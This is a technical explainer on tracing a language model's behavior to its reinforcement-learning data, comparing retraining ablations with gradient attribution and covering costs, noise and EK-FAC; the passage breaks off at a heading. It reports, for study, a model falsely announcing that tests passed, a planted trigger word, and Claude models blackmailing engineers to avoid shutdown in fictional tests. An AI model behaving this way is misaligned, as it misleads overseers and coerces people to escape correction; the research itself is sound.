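# What it costs to trace a large model's behavior to its reinforcement-learning data: retraining compared with gradient attribution

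## The two ways of tracing a behavior and how their costs are counted

Training-data attribution is the search for the parts of a model's training that caused a behavior. Those parts may include reinforcement learning, the stage in which a language model attempts tasks and a scorer grades the attempts. Suppose a developer trains a model on about a hundred sources of tasks, such as programming exercises, web research and customer-service conversations, and then notices an unwanted habit. The model ends its coding answers by saying that all tests passed, whether or not it ran any. One source may have rewarded this statement, or ten may each have rewarded it slightly. The developer has to know which sources did so before deciding what to repair.

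A developer can trace a behavior to its reinforcement-learning data in two ways. One is to retrain the model without a suspect source and see whether the behavior goes away. The other is to keep the model as it is and use its gradients to estimate what retraining would have shown. Retraining gives the more trustworthy answer, but each additional suspect source requires more training. Gradient methods can cover all the training examples at once, but their estimates are sometimes poor.

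### How a reward becomes a habit

An environment consists of tasks and the program or model that scores attempts at them. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool use, and its score is the reward. After each batch of rollouts, the training program changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make rollouts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. This change is called a policy update ("policy" is the field's word for a model seen as a way of choosing actions). A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters, which the developer saves from time to time.

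Whether a rollout counts as well rewarded often depends on how other attempts at the same task scored. Under GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the spread of rewards in the group, is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes all the rollout's tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) more likely, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success. If the answers that announced passing tests happened to score above average for their group, training made the announcement more likely along with the good code.

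*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training as alternating rounds. The current model generates a batch of rollouts, the batch updates the model, and the updated model generates the next batch. Removing one rollout in reinforcement learning therefore changes the next update, and the slightly different model that results generates slightly different rollouts from then on. This doesn't happen in supervised training, where the model imitates a fixed set of examples and removing one leaves the others unchanged.

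### Retraining and what it measures

A retraining ablation is a second training run with some data or one environment left out. Each such run, called a branch, can start from the beginning or from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the suspect data. The developer then compares how often the behavior appears in the branch and in the original model.

In reinforcement learning, removing a training sample changes the model and therefore the rollouts it later generates, so the branch has to include those changes. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the effect of one training sample as the change in the final result after removing a single use of it and rerunning all later training with rollouts freshly sampled from the altered model. A branch that reused the old rollouts would measure a different and less useful effect.

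The other difficulty is that results vary by chance. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce a nonsense word whenever a trigger appeared, and ran the training three times with identical settings but different random seeds. The model produced the word for all 20 test prompts after one run, 8 after another and 14 after the third. A developer who ran only one ablation and saw a fall from 20 to 8 might have concluded that the removed data caused the behavior. Developers therefore need replicates, which repeat the same branch with new seeds, and each replicate costs as much as the branch it repeats.

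### The influence function

The standard gradient method goes back to statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, put its question this way: how would the parameters, and so the outputs, change if a given sequence joined the training set? The method gives that example a tiny extra weight in the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) and works out by calculus how far the best-fitting parameters would shift. Removing an example is the same calculation with the sign reversed. For one query and one training example the score is

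g_queryᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g_train

- g_query is the gradient of the query, here the sentence announcing that all tests passed. It is a list with one number per parameter, and each number gives the change in the query's loss for a small change in that parameter. A low loss means that the model finds the sentence probable.
- g_train is the corresponding list for one training example. For a rollout, the advantage multiplies the gradient, so a penalized rollout counts in the opposite direction from a rewarded one.
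- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how sharply the loss bends as the parameters move in each direction.
- λ is the damping term, a small positive number, and I is the identity matrix, so that λI adds the same amount of curvature in every direction.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient is the push that one example exerted on the parameters. The inverse matrix shrinks this push in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data holds the parameters in place there, and enlarges it where the loss is flat. The raised T marks a dot product, which multiplies the query's gradient with the rescaled push entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive score means the example made the announcement more likely.

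Damping is needed because large networks have many flat directions. If a direction is exactly flat, H has no inverse. If it is nearly flat, with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse multiplies the push by 1,000. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces that multiplier to about 10 and barely changes the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 10. Even with damping, nobody computes H itself for a large model, because it has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Practical methods use an approximation such as EK-FAC, which treats the network layer by layer.

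Gradient attribution estimates the effect of a small change to the current model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks. The functions better approximate the effect of training on the new example while keeping the model close to its current parameters and outputs. The researchers also expect the method to miss large reorganizations of what a model has learned.

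Reinforcement learning adds a further error to gradient estimates, because they usually rely on saved rollouts and ignore the ones an altered model would have written. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Hu and colleagues warned that the errors might compound exponentially over rounds, so they applied their method to one round at a time. Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same people, later derived an estimate with a separate term for the changed rollouts. In tests on two simulated robots, dropping that term made almost no difference to accuracy, but the tests covered only two consecutive rounds, and a language model may go through hundreds. Their theoretical bound on the error grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided the learning rate is small and shrinks on a set schedule. The size of the error in ordinary training of a large model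 is therefore still unknown.

### From parameters and tokens to GPU-hours

The cost of all these procedures follows from two numbers: N, the model's parameters, and D, the tokens it processes. (For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, N counts the ones in use.)

In a forward pass, where the model reads text and computes its predictions, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so N parameters and D tokens take 2ND operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes twice as many operations because each layer needs gradients for both its weights and its inputs (*CWM*, 2025). The weight gradients determine the update, and the input gradients carry the error signal back to earlier layers. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each set of gradients takes 2ND operations, so a full training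 update takes about 6ND.

An attribution method can skip part of this computation. In each layer, the weight gradient is a product of the layer's inputs and the error signal from later layers. LoGRA, introduced by Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, compresses both before multiplying them. This produces a projected gradient small enough to save, without computing the full weight gradient. The forward pass takes 2ND and the error signal another 2ND, for a total of about 4ND plus a little for the compression. A method that needs the full gradients takes 6ND, the same as training.

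These rules leave out the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which made the 6ND estimate standard, treats this compute as small for texts shorter than about twelve times the model's width. For a width of 8,192, that limit is about 98,000 tokens. Long rollouts with many tool calls can reach that length, and 4ND and 6ND then underestimate the compute they need.

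EleutherAI's *transformer math* calculates running time by dividing total operations by the hardware's actual throughput. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a billion tokens of training data, a pass for projected gradients needs 4 × 8 billion × 1 billion operations, or 3.2 × 10¹⁹. Choe and colleagues ran such a pass on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 4,696 tokens per second on one A100, an Nvidia data-center chip. At that speed, a billion tokens take about 213,000 seconds, or 59 A100 GPU-hours, which costs about $240 at the cloud rental price they quote of $4 an hour.

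The same figures imply about 150 trillion operations per second, a little under half of the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion. Dividing by the peak would have given an estimate of 28 hours. Estimates of this kind should always start from a measured speed, or at least a realistic fraction of the rated one.

A branch takes more compute than 6ND because the altered model has to generate its own rollouts to train on. Each generated token requires a forward pass, which adds 2ND and brings the total to about 8ND if each rollout is used for one update. For the 8-billion-parameter example, that is 118 A100 GPU-hours at the same throughput, but generation rarely reaches that throughput because a model produces its tokens one after another. The environments also need compute, for example to run test suites or grader models. The gradient pass uses existing rollouts, so it requires no compute for generation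 or environments.

So one branch takes at least twice as much compute as one pass over all the training data, and a developer may need many branches. Leaving out each of the hundred environments in turn, with three replicates each, takes 300 branches, or 2,400ND, compared with 4ND for the single pass. A developer could use less compute by leaving out half the environments, checking whether the announcement disappears, and repeatedly halving the group responsible. Seven rounds are enough to isolate one environment in a hundred, and with three replicates per round they take about 168ND. But this works only if a single environment is responsible and removing fifty at once does not change the model so much that the comparison becomes meaningless.

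### Four separate costs

The halving search also takes as much calendar time as seven consecutive training runs, because each round depends on the result of the previous one. A total in GPU-hours doesn't show this, so it helps to count four costs separately.

One-time compute is the compute the developer uses before tracing any behavior. For a gradient method that keeps a store of gradients, this is the index pass, a single run over all training examples that computes and saves their projected gradients. Retraining needs no preparation except keeping checkpoints.

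Compute per query is the compute each new question adds. Once the store of gradients exists, a new query requires computing one gradient, multiplying it by the inverse matrix, and taking the dot product of the result with every saved gradient. Retraining also allows some reuse, because a developer who has trained a model without environment 37 can test it for any number of habits, but they can't use that model to measure the effect of environment 38.

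Storage is the disk space for saved gradients, rollouts and checkpoints. Saving training gradients takes more storage but reduces the compute per query, because otherwise the developer has to compute them again for each new batch of queries.

Waiting time is how long it takes the developer to get an answer. An index pass splits well across chips because each example's gradient is independent of the others, so 59 hours on one A100 could become about an hour on 59 of them. A branch is harder to speed up because each update starts from the parameters the previous one produced. If the gradients are stored, loading them may take much longer than the arithmetic. In one test in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), loading gradients from disk took 96 percent of a 211-second search.

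### How to score the answers

The compute an attribution method takes should be reported with its accuracy, because a wrong ranking of rollouts is worth little even if it takes little compute. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the accuracy measure that most of this literature uses, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The evaluator draws many random subsets of the training data, all the same size (half the data, for instance), trains a model on each, and records each model's output on a query. The evaluator then predicts each output by adding up the attribution method's scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

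Park and colleagues put the number of retrained models at 100 to 500. In reinforcement learning, a run on half the data takes about 4ND of compute, as much as a full index pass, so checking a method this way takes at least 100 times as much compute as the index pass. This is why LDS figures come from small models. LDS also scores a method on how well it ranks random halves of the data, whereas the developer with the unwanted announcement cares about a few rollouts at the top of the list.

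For larger models, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) proposed the tail-patch score in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They train the finished model for one step on a single retrieved example and measure the rise in the probability of the target text, averaging over the top ten examples for each query. Li and colleagues instead took one step on all the top examples at once and retuned the learning rate, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. On a small model, they found that tail-patch scores rose with LDS for the gradient methods. The method that departed most from this pattern compared the model's internal representations and used no gradients. This is a reason for some caution, since a test that consists of a gradient step may favor methods that search by gradient.

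A good tail-patch score shows that an example can strengthen a behavior, but not that the behavior came from it. Influential examples also don't have to resemble the behavior. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, an old keyword-search method, was better than their gradient method at finding passages that stated a fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to state it. A developer who searches the rollouts for "all tests passed" may therefore miss the ones that did the most to teach the model to write that phrase.

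Li and colleagues measured costs and LDS together on GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million parameters, with about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries:

| Method | One-time pass | Kept on disk | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, large store | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoGRA, medium store | 19 minutes | 144 GiB | 56 seconds | 0.21 |
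| LoGRA, small store | 16 minutes | 36 GiB | 16 seconds | 0.14 |

EK-FAC is the most accurate and needs almost no disk, but it goes through the training data again for every batch of queries. LoGRA answers in minutes or seconds, but its accuracy falls as the store of gradients shrinks. Even an LDS of 0.39 is a loose correlation, good enough for choosing which training examples to test by retraining but too weak to establish that any one of them caused the behavior. Most of the accuracy comes from the curvature matrix, H. When Li and colleagues kept the 575 GiB store but compared gradients by plain dot product, without H, the LDS dropped to 0.06.

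## Retraining without the suspect data: a planted behavior and a smaller stand-in model

Testing a tracing method requires a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal, whose three identically configured runs ended so differently, planted one in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples, which paired two made-up words, "frobnitz" in the prompt and "QZXBT" in the answer. The warm-up was necessary because reinforcement learning can only reward behavior the model already produces occasionally.

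The model then trained for 1,000 GRPO steps with 16 rollouts each, or 16,000 rollouts per run. During the first 200 steps, a program picked about half the rollouts at random and added a bonus of 8 to the reward of any of these that contained QZXBT. Roughly 1,500 rollouts per run received the bonus, and they are the known cause of the behavior. The measure of the behavior was the share of 20 new frobnitz prompts that the finished model answered with QZXBT. Nautiyal released the setup and its tests as BehaviorTrace.

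### Removing the boosted rollouts

Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of the behavior by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on three seeds, or 7, 3 and 6 prompts out of 20. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, did not change the rate on any seed.

These figures come from an earlier, closely matched setup in which the bonus was available throughout training, rather than only in the first 200 steps. The runs also predate the checks Nautiyal added to confirm that each run starts fresh and processes its full number of rollouts. Those checks caught one bad run, which had silently resumed an interrupted attempt and mixed the checkpoints of both. A similar fault could have affected the leave-out runs, but to explain the results it would have had to cause a drop on all three seeds and no change in any of the controls.

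The random control may have been a weak test. Under GRPO, when all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group leaves the model unchanged. If many of the randomly chosen rollouts came from such groups, removing them would have had little effect. A stricter control would remove rollouts that changed the parameters about as much as the boosted ones but did not contain QZXBT.

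On seed 0, the model retrained without the boosted rollouts still wrote QZXBT for about 65 percent of the prompts, because the warm-up had already taught it the association. A developer who checked only whether the behavior disappeared would have concluded that the boosted rollouts weren't responsible, although they accounted for about a third of it. An ablation has to measure how much a behavior decreases, and whatever remains may come from an earlier stage of training.

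Nautiyal reports no GPU-hours, but we can estimate them roughly with the 8ND formula. If a rollout averaged 300 tokens, one run processed 4.8 million tokens and needed about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which would take about six minutes on an A100 at 150 trillion operations per second. Even if slow generation made the run twenty times longer, it would take about two A100 GPU-hours. The leave-out test needed three versions of the run on each of three seeds, or nine runs, so the whole test would fit into about 20 A100 GPU-hours.

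### Gradient methods on the same behavior

BehaviorTrace also tests whether gradients can find the boosted rollouts without retraining. Nautiyal compressed each training step's gradient to 65,536 numbers, compared it with the gradient of writing QZXBT, and ranked the steps. The score is the share of the top N rollouts that were boosted, where N is the total number of boosted rollouts. Guessing would score about 0.09.

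| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the QZXBT gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style estimate | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Similarity summed over checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |

The targeted methods score more than four times chance, but the method in the last row, which uses no information about QZXBT, beats the best of them on two of the three seeds. This is because GRPO computes advantages in a way that gives groups with equal rewards no gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, so the steps with boosted rollouts had large gradients whatever behavior the bonus was rewarding. Among the early steps that had changed the model, every method, including random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance. The methods identified when the model was learning, but not which rollouts had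 taught it the word.

The test's design caused part of this failure. All 16 rollouts in a step shared one gradient, so no ranking could separate them. A baseline modeled on Hu and colleagues' one-round-at-a-time method scored zero because it searched only late rollouts, and the boosted ones were all early.

Nautiyal therefore also computed a gradient for each rollout. The training logs contained only hashes (short fingerprints) of the text, so the test used new rollouts from the checkpoint at step 100. A developer who wants to trace rollouts later has to save the rollouts themselves. The test measured how often a method ranked a rollout with QZXBT above one without it from the same group. Random ranking would score 0.5.

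At that checkpoint the model wrote QZXBT in 82 to 93 percent of its answers. Answers without the word were therefore unusual, and the probability the model assigned to a text predicted whether it contained QZXBT at least as well as any gradient method did. After a correction for this, the direction of the gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and its size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Direction failed on seed 0 and size failed on seed 1. On a second batch of rollouts from the seed-1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, too close to chance to count as a success. A developer with only one run and one batch could have concluded either that a method worked or that it failed.

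One result did hold on all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient of QZXBT in the model's real answers. It did not match the gradient of an artificial query that placed QZXBT at the start of the reply, and on one seed it pointed the opposite way. A query should therefore use the behavior in its natural context, and scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole rollouts. Nautiyal treats this only as a lead, because the test used only one nonsense word.

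The rollout test used a cosine comparison, which has no curvature matrix. In the GPT-2 measurements of Li and colleagues, most of the accuracy came from that matrix, so an influence function might have done better. But nobody has tested one on a comparable case, so it has not been shown to find the responsible rollouts in this kind of training.

### How many replicates one answer takes

The behavior rates of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 in Nautiyal's main setup have a standard deviation of 0.3. Measuring on only 20 prompts adds an error of about 0.1, so most of the spread comes from real differences between the trained models, which more test prompts would not remove. The bonus may have widened the spread, since a model that happens to write QZXBT more often early in training receives the bonus more often and learns the word faster.

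A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to tell an effect from this noise. For a comparison of two groups of runs (called arms), one with the suspect data and one without it, each arm needs

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power). The three leave-out drops average 0.27, more than a quarter of the behavior. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives about 20 runs per arm, or 40 in total, to detect a drop of that size.

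The figure of 20 runs per arm is rough, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The 95 percent confidence interval for σ starts at about 0.16, and a σ that low would require 6 runs per arm. Because the rate must lie between 0 and 1, σ could be as high as about 0.5, which would require 55 runs per arm.

Developers often overlook this noise because the error bars on a benchmark score usually cover only the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same supervised training, changing only the seed, and found variation between runs about twice as large as the usual error bar. Many published differences between two single runs may be smaller than that variation.

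Sharing seeds between a branch and its baseline reduces the number of runs needed. If both start from the same parameters and see the remaining tasks in the same order, much of the random variation is common to both and cancels when the developer subtracts one result from the other. The developer then needs only enough runs to average out the variation that remains in the difference. In Nautiyal's leave-out test, the drops have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so four pairs, or eight runs, would be enough. The three pairs already run just reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.047).

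*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) offers some evidence that pairing runs by seed works in reinforcement learning, even though the altered model soon writes different rollouts from the same seed. The paper compares models trained with GRPO and with a modified algorithm, using the same three seeds for each, on six mathematics benchmarks. With 1.5 billion parameters, the scores within each arm had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points, but the gains on the three seeds were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. By these figures, pairing cut the number of runs needed by a factor of about 19, and by a factor of 5 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both factors rest on only three seeds and on benchmark accuracy, which may vary less between runs than an unusual behavior does.

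Accuracy can be very steady across seeds. *WinDOM* (2026) describes three GRPO runs that started from the same checkpoint of a model that finds buttons and other elements on a computer screen. The seed changed the selection of 8,000 training prompts, their order and the sampling of rollouts, yet accuracy differed by at most 0.9 percentage points. The amount of noise varies by behavior, so a developer has to repeat the baseline a few times for each behavior before planning any ablation.

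The size of the effect matters as much as the noise, because halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. If benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula gives 16 runs per arm for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 98 for a 2-point gain. For the model that announces passing tests, if a single environment caused the behavior, that could be easy to confirm. If ten environments each contributed a tenth of a 0.27 effect, confirming any one of them without pairing would take about 2,000 runs per arm.

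Behaviors that nobody planted may well have such scattered causes. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed suspect examples from the supervised training data of OLMo, an open model, and retrained it. For most of the broad habits they studied, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, this had little effect. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a better outcome for a narrower problem. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had started to comply with harmful requests during preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the flagged pairs and retraining reduced the behavior significantly. Neither case involved rollouts, but both are closer to a developer's situation than the experiment that planted a nonsense word with a bonus of 8.

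The general cost of an ablation study is

environments × replicates × cost of one branch

plus the replicates of the baseline, which all the comparisons can share. At 8ND per branch, a hundred environments with 20 replicates each take 16,000ND, as much as 4,000 index passes. With four shared-seed replicates the total falls to 3,200ND. A hundred separate tests would also produce about five false alarms at the usual threshold, and a threshold strict enough to prevent them multiplies the runs by about 2.4. The halving search for a single guilty environment would take 224ND with four replicates per round.

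### Anthropic's search for the cause of blackmail

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes retraining experiments on a behavior the company had not planted. In fictional scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials. A longer account by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, lists three possible causes. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. The behavior might have spread from other training, such as training for capabilities. Or the model might have picked it up from ordinary text, including science fiction, and later training might have failed to remove it.

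To test whether alignment data, which is intended to teach good conduct, had caused the blackmail, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a Haiku-class model, the company's smaller type. Post-training comprises the stages that follow the initial training on text, and this run concentrated on alignment data. If that data were the cause, the rate of misaligned behavior should have risen during the run, but it fell slightly and leveled off early. Anthropic concluded that the behavior came largely from the initial training and that post-training had done too little to reduce it. Nearly all of the alignment data consisted of chats without tools, whereas the blackmail scenarios had the model acting on its own with tools.

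Another experiment started with four versions of a Haiku-class model. One, the baseline, had only generic supervised training. The other three had trained on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants the model to have, and then on different sets of conversations. All four then went through reinforcement learning on environments that targeted harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead, and the baseline also improved. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that neither the alignment training nor the capability training was the source.

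The experiment gives better evidence about the alignment training than about the capability training. Its reinforcement learning used only harmlessness environments, so a programming environment that rewarded ruthless pursuit of a goal would have been missing from all four runs. Ruling out the capability environments as a cause would require comparing a run with them to one without them.

Adding data gave Anthropic's explanation more support. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. They also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the harmlessness environments. The tasks never required the tools, yet scores on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave improved slightly faster. These results are consistent with a gap in the earlier training. A leave-out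 ablation could not have found that gap, because the cause was not data that could be removed. A gradient search over the rollouts would still have ranked them, and the developer might have mistaken the top-ranked ones for the cause.

Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless use with-and-without comparisons routinely. When they suspect a particular environment, they train once with it and once without it, and they test any remedy on a small scale before using it in a large run. Even a clear result doesn't explain why an environment has its effect. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a comparison in which one source of programming tasks, pymethods2test, was the strongest for reinforcement learning. To explain the result, the researchers had to examine about 11,000 rollouts from the best run and 53,000 from a baseline, and compare the model's behavior before and after training. They found, among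 other changes, that the trained model explored more before acting.

### Three ways to make a branch cheaper

A smaller stand-in model gives the most predictable saving, since compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters. But the developer then has to assume that the large model learned the behavior from the same data as the small one. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Haiku-class and Sonnet-class models (Sonnet is the middle size) and acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. In reinforcement learning, if the small model fails every attempt at a hard task, all its rewards are equal and with GRPO it learns nothing from them. An environment that taught the large model a bad habit could therefore look harmless in the small one.

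Retraining from a checkpoint four-fifths of the way through reinforcement learning takes a fifth of the compute of repeating it all, but it measures only the suspect data's effect during the last fifth. In Nautiyal's main setup, restarting from step 200 would have saved only 20 percent of the steps and missed every boosted rollout. Learned behavior can also become hard to reverse. In *WinDOM*, a model that entered reinforcement learning after too much supervised training did not recover with additional GRPO steps. If a model retrained from a late checkpoint still shows the behavior, it may have learned that behavior from the removed environment before the checkpoint.

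The remaining option is a low-rank adapter. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each large one, whose product the model adds to the frozen weights. As Li and colleagues explain, this confines the changes to a small set of directions. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, an adapter of rank 32 has about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 67 million. Compute falls by much less, from about 8ND to 6ND per branch, because generation, the forward pass and the error signal still run through the whole model, and the developer skips only the 2ND for the weight gradients. The larger benefit is memory. The optimizer keeps its several extra numbers per parameter only for the adapter, so the branch may fit on fewer GPUs. But the adapter may not be able to learn the behavior as the full model did. If the behavior doesn't appear in an adapter run, the reason may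 be the adapter and not the missing data, so the baseline needs an adapter too.

The savings multiply, so training a model a tenth the size with an adapter for the last fifth of the run takes 1.5 percent of the compute of a full branch. The study of a hundred environments with four shared-seed replicates would fall from 3,200ND to 48ND, equal to 12 index passes on the full model. Combining the savings also means relying on all three assumptions. A developer could sensibly use such branches to pick a few suspects, then test those with full-size runs.

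Some questions can be answered without reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their data experiments with supervised training because it was faster to repeat, and they report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. Their best dataset, which consisted of advice to users with ethical dilemmas, had only 3 million tokens, which an 8-billion-parameter model can train on in about 16 minutes on one A100. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers, the misalignment rate rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. Leaving out the revision of the prompts gave 2 percent, within the error bars. But supervised training can't reproduce a habit that depends on the model discovering what a scorer rewards, and the false report of passing tests may be such a habit.

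### The retraining needed to grade attribution methods

Researchers also rely on retraining to evaluate gradient methods. To compute the LDS of their method LoRIF, Li and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained GPT-2 small five times on each to average out the noise, for a total of 500 runs. Testing LoGRA on small benchmarks took up to 1,800 retrainings.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of removing a single training example. They chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences to test. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within each seed, all the models started from the same parameters and saw the same batches in the same order, except that the batch with the missing sequence had seven entries instead of eight. Even with runs paired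 this closely, the researchers averaged over 50 seeds because one sequence has so small an effect. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

Another of their tests is closer to a developer's ablation. For ten queries, Li and colleagues removed the examples that each method ranked highest or lowest and retrained on three seeds, which took another 480 runs. Removing the quarter of the data that LoGRA ranked highest raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, by 12.7 on average, while removing the lowest-ranked quarter reduced it by 4.1. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so the difference between them comes from which examples were missing. Comparing them with the original model is harder, because removing data also reduced the number of training steps. A developer who removes an environment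 has the same problem and must either shorten the run or add tasks from the other environments, which changes their influence too.

Li and colleagues did all their retraining on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. To grade a method the same way on the reinforcement learning of an 8-billion-parameter model with a billion training tokens, a researcher would need 500 runs at 4ND FLOPs each. At the speed of the A100 example, those runs would take about 29,500 GPU-hours and cost about $118,000 at $4 an hour. The index pass they would check costs about $240.

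## Anthropic's influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Gradient attribution methods such as influence functions rank training examples without retraining the model. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto computed them for four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. These research models had only been pretrained on text, so the experiments did not involve reinforcement learning.

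Influence functions had been limited to small models because two steps took too much computation. The first was multiplying a query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix. This required an iterative solver, which had to start again for every query and could need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient. The second was computing a gradient for every training example in the search. EK-FAC made the first step fast. The second still took a lot of computation, which most of the paper's other techniques try to reduce.

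### EK-FAC step by step

The method replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that assumes the model's outputs change linearly with its parameters. This matrix has no negative curvature, so it is always invertible after damping. EK-FAC also handles each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. For a layer with d inputs and p outputs, the procedure is as follows.

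1. Collect the covariances. The developer runs the model on a sample of text, draws next tokens from the model's own predictions, and runs a backward pass on them. For each layer, this gives the inputs and the output gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. Averaging the products of all pairs of inputs gives a d × d matrix, A. Doing the same with the output gradients gives a p × p matrix, S.
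2. Take the eigenvectors of A and S. These are directions along which the inputs, or the output gradients, vary without being correlated. Pairing each input direction with each output direction gives dp directions for the layer's weights.
3. Refit the eigenvalues. An older method, K-FAC, estimates the curvature along each weight direction by multiplying the input eigenvalue by the output eigenvalue. That is correct only if the inputs and output gradients are independent. EK-FAC makes another pass over the sample and measures the average squared gradient along each direction.
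4. Apply the inverse to the query gradient. The developer rewrites the query gradient in terms of the weight directions, divides each component by its refitted eigenvalue plus the damping term, and converts the result back.
5. Take the dot product of this rescaled query gradient with the gradient of each training example.

The fitting in steps 1 to 3 happens once per checkpoint. Each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications before the dot products. Grosse and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

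Refitting also helps account for correlations between tokens, a difficulty particular to language models. A sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' contributions, which are often correlated, for instance when the whole text is about one topic. The covariances in step 1 ignore these correlations, but step 3 uses the summed gradients, so the curvature along each chosen direction includes them.

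### One small layer by hand

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, so it has two weights. The fitting sample contains only two cases, which occur equally often. In case 1 the inputs are (2, 2) and the output gradient is 2. In case 2 the inputs are (1, −1) and the output gradient is 1. The weight gradient is the inputs times the output gradient, so it is (4, 4) in case 1 and (1, −1) in case 2.

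Averaging the products of the inputs gives

A = [2.5 1.5; 1.5 2.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and along (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. S is a single number, the average of 2² and 1², or 2.5. K-FAC would therefore put the curvature at 4 × 2.5 = 10 along (1, 1) and 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 along (1, −1).

These estimates are wrong because the larger inputs always come with the larger output gradient. The gradient (4, 4) has a squared length of 32 and occurs half the time, so the average squared gradient along (1, 1) is 16. Along (1, −1) it is half of 2, or 1. EK-FAC keeps the directions and replaces the estimates of 10 and 2.5 with these averages, 16 and 1.

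Suppose the query gradient is (3, −1), which equals 1 × (1, 1) plus 2 × (1, −1). With a damping of 4, chosen for round numbers, we divide the first component by 20 and the second by 5. The result is 0.05 × (1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, −1), or (0.45, −0.35).

If two training examples have the gradients from cases 1 and 2, their scores are

- (0.45, −0.35) · (4, 4) = 0.4
- (0.45, −0.35) · (1, −1) = 0.8

A plain dot product with the original query gradient would give 8 and 4, the opposite ranking. The example from case 1 has a large gradient, but that gradient points in the direction of steeper curvature.

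### What the speed costs in memory

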